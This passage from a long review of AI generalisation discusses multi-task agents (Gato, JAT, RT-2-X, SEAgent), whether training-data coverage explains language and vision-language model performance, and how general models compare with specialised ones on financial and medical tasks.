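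The difference is huge, but it does not show that training on Atari or text helped the robot. Gato had already trained on about 15,000 successful stacks by the real arm and 387,000 in simulation, which could account for most of the gain. Reed and colleagues tested a similar question in simulation, using the usual red-on-blue task with new shapes. The version trained only on stacking did best overall, ahead of the one trained on everything. Even pre-training on the Control Suite alone was better than pre-training on all the data, both before fine-tuning and after a large amount of it. The broader training was a disadvantage for this task, at least in a network of 364 million weights.

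### More Atari games and an open version of Gato

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, found some transfer between Atari games, although Boxing might suggest that the games have too little in common. They trained a transformer with 200 million weights on recordings of 41 games. The recordings came from DQN networks at every stage of learning, so they included a lot of bad play, and a network that copied all of it would also play badly.

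Their network therefore predicts the return (the total reward to come) before it predicts an action. During play, a program shifts the predicted return upwards by multiplying the probability of each possible return R by

exp(10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

Returns run from −20 to 100, and a return 12 points higher than another gets 2.7 times as much extra weight. Any return to which the network gives zero probability stays at zero. The program picks a return from these adjusted probabilities, and the network chooses a matching action. This produces the kind of play that led to high but realistic scores in the recordings.

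Leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the games, the network's average human-normalised score was 126%, compared with 101% for the recordings it was trained on. Networks trained for a single game still did best. Scores rose steadily across versions with 10, 40 and 200 million weights. CQL, an older kind of method that estimates future rewards much as DQN does, did not improve with size. Lee and colleagues trained each version only once and used games on which DQN was already much better than random play.

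Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned their pre-trained networks on five games left out of the training (Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner), using 1% of the recorded play for each. The pre-trained transformer did best on all five. They did not train a transformer from scratch for comparison, so part of its lead may be due to the method rather than the pre-training. CQL is a fairer test because they tried it with and without pre-training, and it did better with it.

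Pre-training on some Atari games can help with others. It had also helped with Star Gunner in the Actor-Mimic experiments. Atari has many shooting and maze games but few that resemble Boxing. This may explain the different result, although the two teams also used different training methods and amounts of data.

*Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) presents JAT, an open model built on the same plan as Gato. JAT has less than a sixth of Gato's weights, and the team trained it on their own recordings. Because a separate team built it, JAT provides some independent evidence about the method, though it does not test Gato itself.

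| Domain | Gato | JAT |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 93.2% | 86.2% |
| Meta-World | 87.0% | 62.8% |
| Atari | 30.9% | 31.1% |

The two teams measured against different experts, so small differences between their results mean little, but Atari was again by far the weakest domain. Even 31.1% overstates JAT's typical performance there, because a few very high scores raise the average. Without the top and bottom quarters of scores, the average was 14.1%.

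JAT completely failed to learn some Meta-World tasks, such as basketball. All Meta-World tasks have the same inputs and controls, and JAT usually worked without a prompt, so Gallouédec and colleagues suspected that it sometimes could not tell which task it was supposed to do. This confusion could look like interference between tasks even if the network had learned each one well.

Gallouédec and colleagues also trained JAT to predict the next observation, which Gato did not do. On six tasks, this raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's when the prediction error made up 0.5% of the loss. When it made up half, the scores fell. They still knew of no work that showed transfer between domains in models of this kind, though Gato's result with the apples is arguably a small counterexample.

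### Turning a language model into a robot controller

Gato started from random weights and learned text, images and control together, so only a small part of its training was on text and images. *RT-2* (2023), also from Google DeepMind, describes starting instead with a large vision-language model that has already learned from the web. Such a model takes in pictures and text and answers in text, so to control a robot arm it must express movements as text too.

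In *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), each robot action consists of eight numbers. Three set the position of the robot's hand, three set its rotation, one sets the opening of the gripper, and the last marks the end of the task. Each number has 256 possible values. For example, if sideways movement runs from −1 to 1, 128 means almost no movement and 241 means nearly the full distance in one direction.

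The model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl", and writes the eight numbers. A program converts them into a movement, the robot carries it out, and the camera takes a new picture. Training uses the usual text-prediction loss. It combines recorded robot movements with the original web data, which should reduce forgetting.

This method is appealing because the model does not have to learn what an apple is from the robot data. If the robot has practised only with cups and sponges, the model can still learn about apples from the web data. *RT-2* reported much better generalisation as a result.

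### Pooling data from different robots

Robots differ in their arms, cameras and controls, and most laboratories record data only on their own robots. O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 data sets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. When they ran their experiments, they had data from nine kinds of robot arm.

The training data kept most of the differences between robots. Every recording used the same format, with one camera image and a movement of the hand, but the cameras stood in different places. The numbers for the movement meant positions on some robots and speeds on others. The same output could therefore produce very different movements, so the network had to learn to identify the kind of robot from the images.

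RT-1-X and RT-2-X are two networks trained on the pooled data. RT-1-X has 35 million weights and the same design as RT-1, an earlier network for controlling robots. RT-2-X is a version of RT-2 and has 55 billion weights, about 1,600 times as many as RT-1-X.

On five small data sets, RT-1-X did better than the laboratory's own method on four, and its average success rate was about 50% higher. It beat RT-1 networks trained on each robot's data alone by a similar margin. RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same design, so the gain over RT-1 must come from the other robots' data. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the same small network did worse after pooling:

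| Robot and place of the test | Laboratory's own method | RT-1, this robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | not reported | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues concluded that pooling can help even with plentiful data if the network is large enough. The table does not establish this, because RT-2-X is much larger than RT-1 and was also trained on web data, and there is no equally large network trained on one robot's data for comparison. Even with these advantages, RT-2-X clearly beat RT-1 in only one of the three tests. But the results do show that a large network can control several robots without the drop in performance seen with RT-1-X.

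A more direct test of pooling, on Google's robot, compared RT-2-X with an RT-2 of the same size that had learned only from that robot's data. The test used skills and objects that were missing from the Google robot's data but present in the data from another robot, the WidowX. RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. Without the WidowX data in the pool, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 42.8%. This is strong evidence that a robot can learn skills from recordings of a robot with a different body.

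The skills were not new, however, because the WidowX had already performed them. In a separate test with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, pooling made almost no difference. RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X scored 61%, probably because both had the same knowledge from the web.

That knowledge was essential for controlling a robot's arm in a comparison of two networks with 5 billion weights, both trained on the pooled robot data alone. The network that started from a model trained on web text and pictures scored 48.7% on the borrowed skills and 47% on unfamiliar objects and surroundings, while the one that started from random weights scored 0% and 1%. Gato's broad training had been a disadvantage in stacking blocks, but the two cases differ in many ways. RT-2-X was at least 13 times as large as the Gato used in that test, followed written instructions, and had to handle everyday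 objects of the kind that appear in web photographs.

O'Neill and colleagues did not test robots absent from the training data, or robots with very different sensors or ways of moving. Their results are from 2023, so they are better evidence about pooling data than about how well robots perform in 2026.

### Learning five programs separately and then together

Software is easier to practise on than a robot, because a computer can run it many times without breaking anything. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights that controls the mouse and keyboard based on screenshots. They used five programs: the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC, and LibreOffice's word processor and presentation program.

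No person labelled examples for this training. A language model wrote practice tasks, which became harder in each round, and the agent tried them. A second model, the judge, examined the screenshots of each attempt and marked every step as right or wrong. For each right step, the agent then produced eight possible actions. An action earned 1 point if it was of the right kind, such as a click, and up to 1 more for closeness to the marked action. The training compared each reward r with the other seven:

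A = (r − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight)

Actions with a positive A became more likely and those with a negative A less likely. A separate penalty discouraged steps the judge had marked as wrong.

The judge is itself an example of transfer. Sun and colleagues trained it only on recordings from the Chrome browser, then tested it on professional and office programs. Of the attempts it accepted as successful, 69.3% were, compared with 23.5% for the model it started from. Some of this gain may come from learning to handle long series of screenshots, but that skill also carried over from Chrome to the other programs.

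Sun and colleagues compared three ways of training the agent. They trained a separate specialist for each of the five programs, and a single network on all five at once. They also trained a new network to copy 3,500 successful attempts by the specialists, then continued its training by trial and error on all five programs. The table shows success rates on tasks from OSWorld, a public test.

| Program | Before training | Five specialists | One network, all at once | Copied from specialists, then trained further | People |
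|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code | 13.0% | 37.7% | 36.2% | 40.5% | 73.9% |
| GIMP | 23.1% | 38.5% | 39.7% | 42.3% | 73.1% |
| Presentations | 4.3% | 22.0% | 19.9% | 22.7% | 80.9% |
| VLC | 11.8% | 33.3% | 31.4% | 35.3% | 70.6% |
| Word processor | 4.4% | 29.0% | 26.1% | 31.8% | 73.9% |
| Overall | 11.3% | 32.2% | 30.6% | 34.5% | 74.5% |

The model trained on everything at once did worse than the specialists on four of the five programs, but the differences are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 136 tasks, so the overall gap of 1.6 points is about two tasks. Sun and colleagues averaged three runs but did not report how much the results varied between them.

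Copying alone was not enough, since the network scored only 27.9% before its further training. But copying may have given the network a better starting point, with some successful behaviour in every program. The final network also had more training behind it than any one specialist. An extra round might have helped the specialists too, although Sun and colleagues found that the specialists' progress had levelled off after three rounds.

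The two-stage approach resembles Actor-Mimic, which also relied on experts because direct training on several games failed. The combined network here outperformed its teachers, which Actor-Mimic's student did not do on most of its games. But the new network was tested only on programs it had been trained on, so this does not show that it could use an unfamiliar one.

### When pooling helps and when it hurts

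Pooling data from many tasks helps most when a network has few examples from the task itself or from similar ones, provided that what it learns from the other tasks carries over. This is why pooling improved results for robots with small data sets, while the same network did worse on robots with plenty of data. It is also why photographs helped with the apple task only when the network had not trained in similar 3D worlds.

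Whether training on one task helps with another seems to depend more on whether they share a skill than on whether they share a format. The WidowX and Google's robot have different bodies, but one can learn what to do with an object from recordings of the other. Atari games all use the same joystick but often require quite different behaviour.

A pooled network can do worse than specialists for several reasons, which call for different remedies, so a poor joint result is weak evidence that the tasks are incompatible. RT-1-X seems to have been too small for its data, which a larger network could fix. JAT may have been unable to identify some of its tasks, in which case clearer instructions would help more than extra weights. In SEAgent, the order of training mattered, and in the earlier Atari work with PopArt, much of the problem was the size of the rewards.

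Almost all these measurements come from the people who built the systems. The robot trials took place in several laboratories, but those laboratories were partners in the project. JAT is the closest to an outside check, and it reproduced Gato's breadth more successfully than it demonstrated transfer.

By 2025, the claim that each trained system does one thing was false for games, software and robots as well as for language. The claim that these systems need a lot of data was more accurate. Gato's recordings came from experts that had each trained at length, and the robot project needed recordings from dozens of laboratories. SEAgent's agent generated its own practice for its new training instead of using human demonstrations, but that is possible only where mistakes do little harm and there is a way to judge the result.

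## 2023 to 2026: generalisation or coverage of the training data

GPT-3 could translate, add numbers and answer quiz questions without being trained specifically for any of these tasks. But its training text came mostly from the web, which contains many examples of all three. A sceptic can therefore accept GPT-3's scores and still deny that it generalises. On this view, a language model looks general because its training data covers nearly everything anyone thinks of testing, and it would fail outside that data, as Marcus's small networks failed on odd numbers.

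The objection is hard to test because coverage comes in degrees. The training data may contain the exact question and its answer, a similar question with different numbers, or only examples of the separate skills the question requires. Most people would call a right answer memorisation in the first case and generalisation in the last, and most of the dispute is about the cases in between.

### The price of a rare concept

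Models that connect pictures with text are easier to check than GPT-3, because many of their training sets are public. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched five of these sets. Ten of the models they studied were versions of CLIP, an OpenAI design that learns to match pictures with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with one caption per category, such as "A photo of a goldfish", and picks the closest. Most researchers call this zero-shot use, but Udandarao and colleagues reserved the term for concepts absent from a model's training data.

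They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test sets. For each concept they counted the training samples in which it appeared in both the caption and, according to an image-tagging program, the picture. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count, both for CLIP and for 24 models that generate images:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(f)

Here f is the number of training samples that show the concept, and a and b are constants. b is the gain from ten times as many samples. Suppose, for example, that b is 10 percentage points and a model recognises a concept 30% of the time after 100 samples.

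| Samples of the concept | Accuracy | Extra samples for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 900,000 |

Each further gain of 10 points requires ten times as much data as the one before. If a tenfold increase in data gave a gain of 20 points instead, each gain of 10 would require about three times as much data as the last, but the amount needed would still grow without limit. Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training sets, so collecting more data of every kind is an inefficient way to learn them. The supply of human text is also limited.

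Near-copies of the test pictures do not fully explain the pattern. When Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million most similar samples from a training set of 200 million, accuracy fell a lot but still followed the logarithm of the count. The pattern also held for models trained only on computer-generated pictures and captions.

But the line compares different concepts rather than following one concept as its data grows, and rare concepts may be harder in themselves. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of that drop may come from distinctions that would be difficult even with plenty of pictures, such as telling a wormsnake from other small brown snakes. Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went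 with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for the better ones.

Changing how often a concept appears in training is a better test of whether frequency affects accuracy. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) presents a method that uses rare concepts more often during training. With half as many samples, it did better than an existing training method, RECLIP, on rare concepts and almost as well on common ones. So frequency matters, and choosing the data well can reduce the data requirement shown in the table. Frequency cannot explain why some common categories still had low accuracy.

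### New combinations of familiar things

If a model must see every combination of objects in training, no data set will be large enough. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, including several of Udandarao's co-authors, tested whether CLIP must in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). They took two standard collections of captioned photographs and kept only the samples whose objects had each appeared in CLIP's training data but never all together. CLIP then had to find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph.

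It found photographs about as well for new combinations as for familiar ones, and captions only slightly less well. How well it did depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate counts:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_n)^(1/n)

If one object has 10,000 training samples and another has 100, the geometric mean is 1,000, far below the ordinary average of 5,050. The rarer object therefore limits performance on the combination, as one would expect if the model recognises each object separately and must get all of them right.

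This is a good reply to the strong form of the objection, which treats a model as a store of examples, but it has two weaknesses. First, a photograph with five objects counted as new even if four of them had often appeared together in training. Second, a model can find the right photograph from a list of its objects without knowing, for example, whether a dog is chasing a cat or being chased by it. Wiedemer and colleagues expected such cases to be less predictable.

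Other evidence suggests that combinations do matter. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how much more often two concepts occur together than they would by chance:

PMI = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

If concepts a and b each appear in 1% of samples, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, ten times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 10. Accuracy rose strongly with PMI, both in CLIP and in larger models that use CLIP to answer questions about pictures. CLIP can therefore handle new combinations, but its knowledge of an object depends partly on what usually appears with it.

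Language models also benefit from training data that resembles the test. An Apple study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, compared ways of selecting text by training more than 500 models. Models trained on text similar to the test questions matched models trained on a strong general selection with 2.1 times as much computing power. Results improved on nine of ten tasks. A higher benchmark score may therefore partly reflect a better choice of text. But models trained on text selected for one varied group of tests also did at least as well on other tests as models trained on the usual selections. Larger models needed less strict selection.

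### Functions outside the training mixture

Researchers can know exactly what the training data covers when they use small artificial tasks. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function families, such as linear functions and sine waves. As in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the input was some pairs of x and y from one function, and the network had to predict the next y.

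The workshop paper *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?* reported that when the training mixture of function families was balanced, having to work out which family a function came from barely reduced accuracy. For families that were rare in training, the results were erratic, and more examples in the input did not always improve the predictions.

Yadlowsky and colleagues then tested the network on functions from outside its training mixture. When they added a linear function to a sine wave, the network predicted the sum well only if one of the two parts dominated. It also failed on sine waves with frequencies far from those it was trained on. Many readers took the study as proof that transformers cannot go beyond their training data.

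That conclusion is too broad to draw from small networks trained on a handful of families. Nothing in their training required them to combine two functions, so it didn't teach them how. Raventós and colleagues' networks solved new tasks once they had trained on enough different ones, but all those tasks belonged to one family. The two results are consistent if a network generalises in the ways its training tasks vary. A network trained on many slopes can handle a new slope, and one trained on many kinds of sums of functions might handle a new sum. Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly on a commercial language model, because nobody can list the families of tasks in its training text.

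### Arithmetic in base 9 and unlikely answers

Researchers can, however, take a task that is common on the web and change one of its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with eleven tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and a 1 in the second column stands for nine. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with 2 left over. The method is the same except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

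GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 and much worse in base 9. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Across the eleven tasks, the models usually did better than guessing on the altered versions but consistently worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues also used simple questions to check that the models understood the changed rule, so misunderstanding does not explain the whole gap.

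The models had therefore learned something more general than a table of sums, but it depended on the usual conditions. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least at first, though a person with a pencil and enough time could get nearly every sum right. A full comparison would require knowing how quickly people and models improve with practice.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) kept the task the same and varied how likely the correct answer was as English text. In one test, the model had to decode a message in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Shifting each letter back gives the answer, whether it is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

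A language model's training explains why this happens. If the model is unsure about a few letters, it can fill the gaps with whatever is most probable in ordinary text:

p(answer | message) ∝ p(message | answer) × p(answer)

p(answer) helps to correct small decoding errors when the answer is an ordinary sentence, but it pulls the model towards a more common, wrong sentence when the answer is unusual. A model that decoded every letter with certainty would not show this effect, because p(message | answer) would be zero for every answer but one.

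Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer, should be better at this. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview. On the cipher, it got 92% right when the answers were the most likely sentences and 47% when they were the least likely. The gap in percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's, but o1-preview did almost as well on unlikely sentences as GPT-4 had on likely ones. It also improved a great deal on rare versions of common tasks, such as making a word from the second letter of each word in a list instead of the first.

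In early 2025, models still did worse on altered problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewrote difficult competition problems so that they looked much the same but the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the rewritten problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some of the rewritten problems were harder, which accounts for part of the drop. In other cases the models applied the original method even though it no longer worked, which is the kind of error the coverage objection predicts.

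These results come from models that were several generations old by late 2026, so they are a poor guide to the gap's current size. They do show that better training can shrink the gap, and that a higher average score does not by itself remove it.

### Test questions in the training data

The most direct form of coverage is contamination, where the test questions themselves are in the training data. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this by flagging test examples that shared a long sequence of words with the training text. In a quarter of the tests, they flagged more than half the examples. In most cases, GPT-3 scored nearly the same on the remaining examples as on the full test, so copied answers probably did not explain its results overall. However, this method misses reworded or translated questions, and it flags a reading test whose passage was on the web even if the questions were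 not.

Testing models on newly written questions avoids contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on over a thousand new problems, which people wrote to match a popular school mathematics test in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the original test, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Contamination had therefore inflated some scores, but the best models could do school arithmetic on problems they had not seen.

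The International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 was a harder test. Each year it sets six new problems for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each problem requires a proof in many steps, so it can't be solved by a lucky guess. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its own.

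The training data could not have contained the answers to these olympiad problems, but it could have contained the methods, because such problems draw on a known stock of techniques and thousands of older ones are on the web with solutions. Human contestants prepare with the same material, so a sceptic who calls this coverage has to explain why it isn't also coverage when a student does it. Other tests, including the ARC puzzles, try to exclude familiar methods as well as familiar answers.

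### How a network can learn both rules and exceptions

Competent English speakers need both rules and memorisation. They form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but have memorised "went" as the past tense of "go". Yet in these disputes, people often treat signs that a model has memorised something as evidence that it has not learned a rule. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Physical Review X, November 2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová worked out mathematically when one learner can both learn a rule and memorise facts.

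In their model, each training example x is a list of d random numbers with a label, y, of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a rule:

y = sign(w·x)

where w is a hidden list of d numbers, the same for every example. With probability ε, the label is a coin toss, which the learner can only memorise. Farné and colleagues call such an example a fact. The learner isn't told which examples are facts. It must recall the facts and also apply the rule to new examples.

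A linear learner has only d numbers to adjust, so it cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. If it found w exactly, it would still get about half the facts wrong, because their labels are random and match the rule only half the time. Any change that fits more of the facts moves its numbers away from w.

A learner with spare capacity can avoid the conflict. One kind, called a kernel method, predicts the label of an example from its similarity to every training example. The similarity can take this simple form:

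K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

Here ρ measures how closely two examples point in the same direction, and the constants μ₁ and μ⋆ set the size of the two terms. If d is 10,000, ρ is typically about 0.01 for two different examples and 1 for an example compared with itself. The ρ term is small between different examples, but thousands of these contributions add up in the direction of the rule and are enough to learn it. The ρ² term is only about 0.0001 between different examples but has its full size when the input is a training example the learner has already seen, so the learner can use it to store an exception with hardly any effect on its other predictions.

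With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per dimension, the right balance between the terms gives perfect recall of the facts and an error of 20.8% on new examples. The lowest error any method could reach is 20.1%. A linear learner can also reach 20.8%, but only if it gives up reliable recall of the facts.

These learners remain inefficient with data even when they have spare capacity. With plenty of data, their error on new examples falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much for an ideal rule-learner. Farné and colleagues proved this for one common loss and found strong numerical evidence for it with another. They do not know whether a network that also learns its own internal features could do better.

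They tested such networks on photographs. Cats had one label, dogs had the other, and 1,228 cars, a fifth of the training set, had random labels. A four-layer network recalled every car's label at the same setting that gave its best results on new cats and dogs. A two-layer network failed to recall some of the car labels. The four-layer result is encouraging, but cars look very different from cats and dogs, which makes these exceptions easier to separate from the regular cases than "went" is from "jumped". Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* extends the theory to simplified transformers, where one part of the internal representation carries the rule and an independent part has room for the facts.

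A large network could memorise every example, so having room for both a rule and memorised examples does not explain why training finds the rule. The blog post *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives a plausible reason. A general solution applies to many examples, so it receives frequent and consistent updates, and the network learns it faster than a separate answer for each example. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports that both people and networks tend towards rules too simple for the data, and that both do better when training begins with simple cases and adds exceptions later.

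Memorising examples can help a model with new ones. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, showed that, in a simple linear case, a model that has memorised rare features separately can make correct predictions when they occur together. So a language model that can recite the answer to a test question may still be able to solve similar questions, although its score on the recited question is little evidence that it can.

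### Animals in front of a different camera

Narrow systems still fail when the setting changes, even after training on very large data sets. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O’Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026), a short article in PLOS Biology, gives the example of a network that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras. The network was trained on over 3 million images from 18 studies across the United States. Its accuracy was about 97% on images from those studies but as low as 36% on other data sets from the same region.

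The three million images came from only 18 studies. Pictures from one camera share the same background, angle and lighting, so after many of them, another adds little new information. The number of studies therefore matters more for coverage than the number of images, as the number of tasks did in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.

The article is an opinion piece, not a new experiment. Its camera result comes from a 2020 study, and 36% was the worst case, so the result cannot show how a general model from 2026 would do on the same pictures. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also suggest that most or all current measures of transferability are severely misleading outside tightly limited uses, but a few examples cannot establish this. But their practical advice is sound. A biologist who wants to know whether a model will work in a particular forest should test it on labelled pictures from that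 forest.

### How far coverage can explain the results

The objection is wrong about the best models if it means that they have stored the answers. Stored answers cannot explain the proofs of July 2025, and CLIP found photographs of combinations that were absent from its training data.

The weaker claim that coverage affects how reliable a model is holds up much better. Coverage predicts many of the failures, including those on rare snakes, sums in base 9, coded messages with strange meanings and images from cameras in unfamiliar forests. A person who understands carrying can apply it in any base, if slowly, whereas GPT-4 seems to have learned a version that worked best in the bases most common in its training data.

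The weaker version is also harder to refute, because a defender can always say that the training data contained something similar. It is testable only if its defenders specify beforehand what counts as similar and how much accuracy should fall without similar data. Udandarao and colleagues did this for single concepts in images. Researchers have no agreed way to count how often the methods a language model uses in a proof appeared in its training data.

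## 2023 to 2026: general models compared with specialised ones

A system that performs many tasks could still do each one worse than a system built only for that task, as often happened with Atari games. This is hard to test fairly for large language models because the general model and the specialised one usually come from different companies and differ in much more than breadth. An ideal test would give both the same starting network, data, computing power and tools, but hardly any published comparisons do this.

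### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) described a language model with 50 billion weights that the financial data company Bloomberg had trained for its own industry. Bloomberg collected 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as company filings and news, and 345 billion tokens of general text, and trained the model on 569 billion of these. On financial tasks, the model beat the general models it was compared with, including one more than three times its size.

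GPT-4 appeared in the same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested it on the same kinds of task and compared both models with small models that were each trained for a single task. The last row of the table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the other rows give F1 scores.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Trained for this task |
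|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence from the news positive or negative? | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Is a post or headline positive about a given subject? | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Calculations from financial reports | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 won four of the five comparisons with BloombergGPT. Both models were given the same number of examples in the input, and neither used outside tools, but their training differed. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, though Li and colleagues suspected that it was much larger than BloombergGPT. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on human feedback to follow instructions. So training on a great deal of financial text did not make up for a weaker model, but it had given BloombergGPT an advantage over most general models of its generation.

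The small specialised models did best at sorting headlines and finding names. The name-finding model used an older statistical method and, as is typical of narrow systems, did well only on documents like those it had trained on. Its score fell from 83 to 17 when it trained on general text instead of similar agreements.

### Medical exams

MedQA, a common test in medicine, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, a language model Google fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five solved examples in its input.

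Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question in the training set. A program discards the reasoning if the answer is wrong.
2. For each test question, the program finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the input, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
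3. GPT-4 answers the question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer counts.

The written reasoning helped most, adding 3.4 points. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with examples that contained its own reasoning and 83.8% with examples that clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions until the end to check that they had not merely tuned the method to the test. GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the rest.

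Whether GPT-4 matched Med-PaLM 2 depended on the prompt. With ordinary examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored lower on seven of nine medical tests, and with Medprompt it matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine. Nori and colleagues did not try Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2, though Google had used elaborate prompts too, with as many as 44 calls to the model per question. Both teams used medical training questions, which Google used to change the model's weights and Nori and colleagues put in the prompt. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published how much computing power its model took to train. Nori and colleagues worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

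Comparing a medical model with the general model it started from is a better way to measure what medical training adds. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) did this for ten medical language models. Nearly all failed to improve consistently on their starting models once each model had its best prompt and the analysis allowed for chance. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of biomedical articles, only one medical model differed significantly from its starting model.

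MedGemma is a medical version of Google's general model Gemma 3. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) reported in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* that MedGemma with 4 billion weights scored 64.1% on MedQA, compared with 52.4% for Gemma 3 at the same size. But MedGemma had trained on other questions from MedQA. On a harder exam from a source it had not trained on, it scored 14.2% and Gemma 3 scored 11.6%, so much of the gain on MedQA may have come from familiarity with the test. A version with 27 billion weights scored 86.2% on MedQA using extra computation while answering, but OpenAI's general model o3 scored 93.3%.

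Specialised training looks better when computing power is limited. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Malaquias Junior and colleagues, who used a fixed amount of computing power to train general and specialised models for law, medicine and accounting in Portuguese. The specialised models did better at every size from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Doll and colleagues' own experiments, on German medical text, suggest caution in judging such models by how their answers read, because a model can sound expert before it has learned the medicine. Answer quality, as rated by another language model, reached 90% of its eventual gain after about 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy needed about 3.5 billion, although this difference in speed was not quite statistically significant.

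### Doctors' own questions

In June 2026, two studies of questions that doctors had asked at work reached opposite conclusions. Both tested OpenEvidence, a specialised system that many American doctors use to look up treatments. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that a team led by Eric Oermann at NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave better answers than OpenEvidence and another specialised system. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In that study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them, and the share of comparisons that OpenEvidence won on accuracy was 24.7 percentage points higher than the share it lost.

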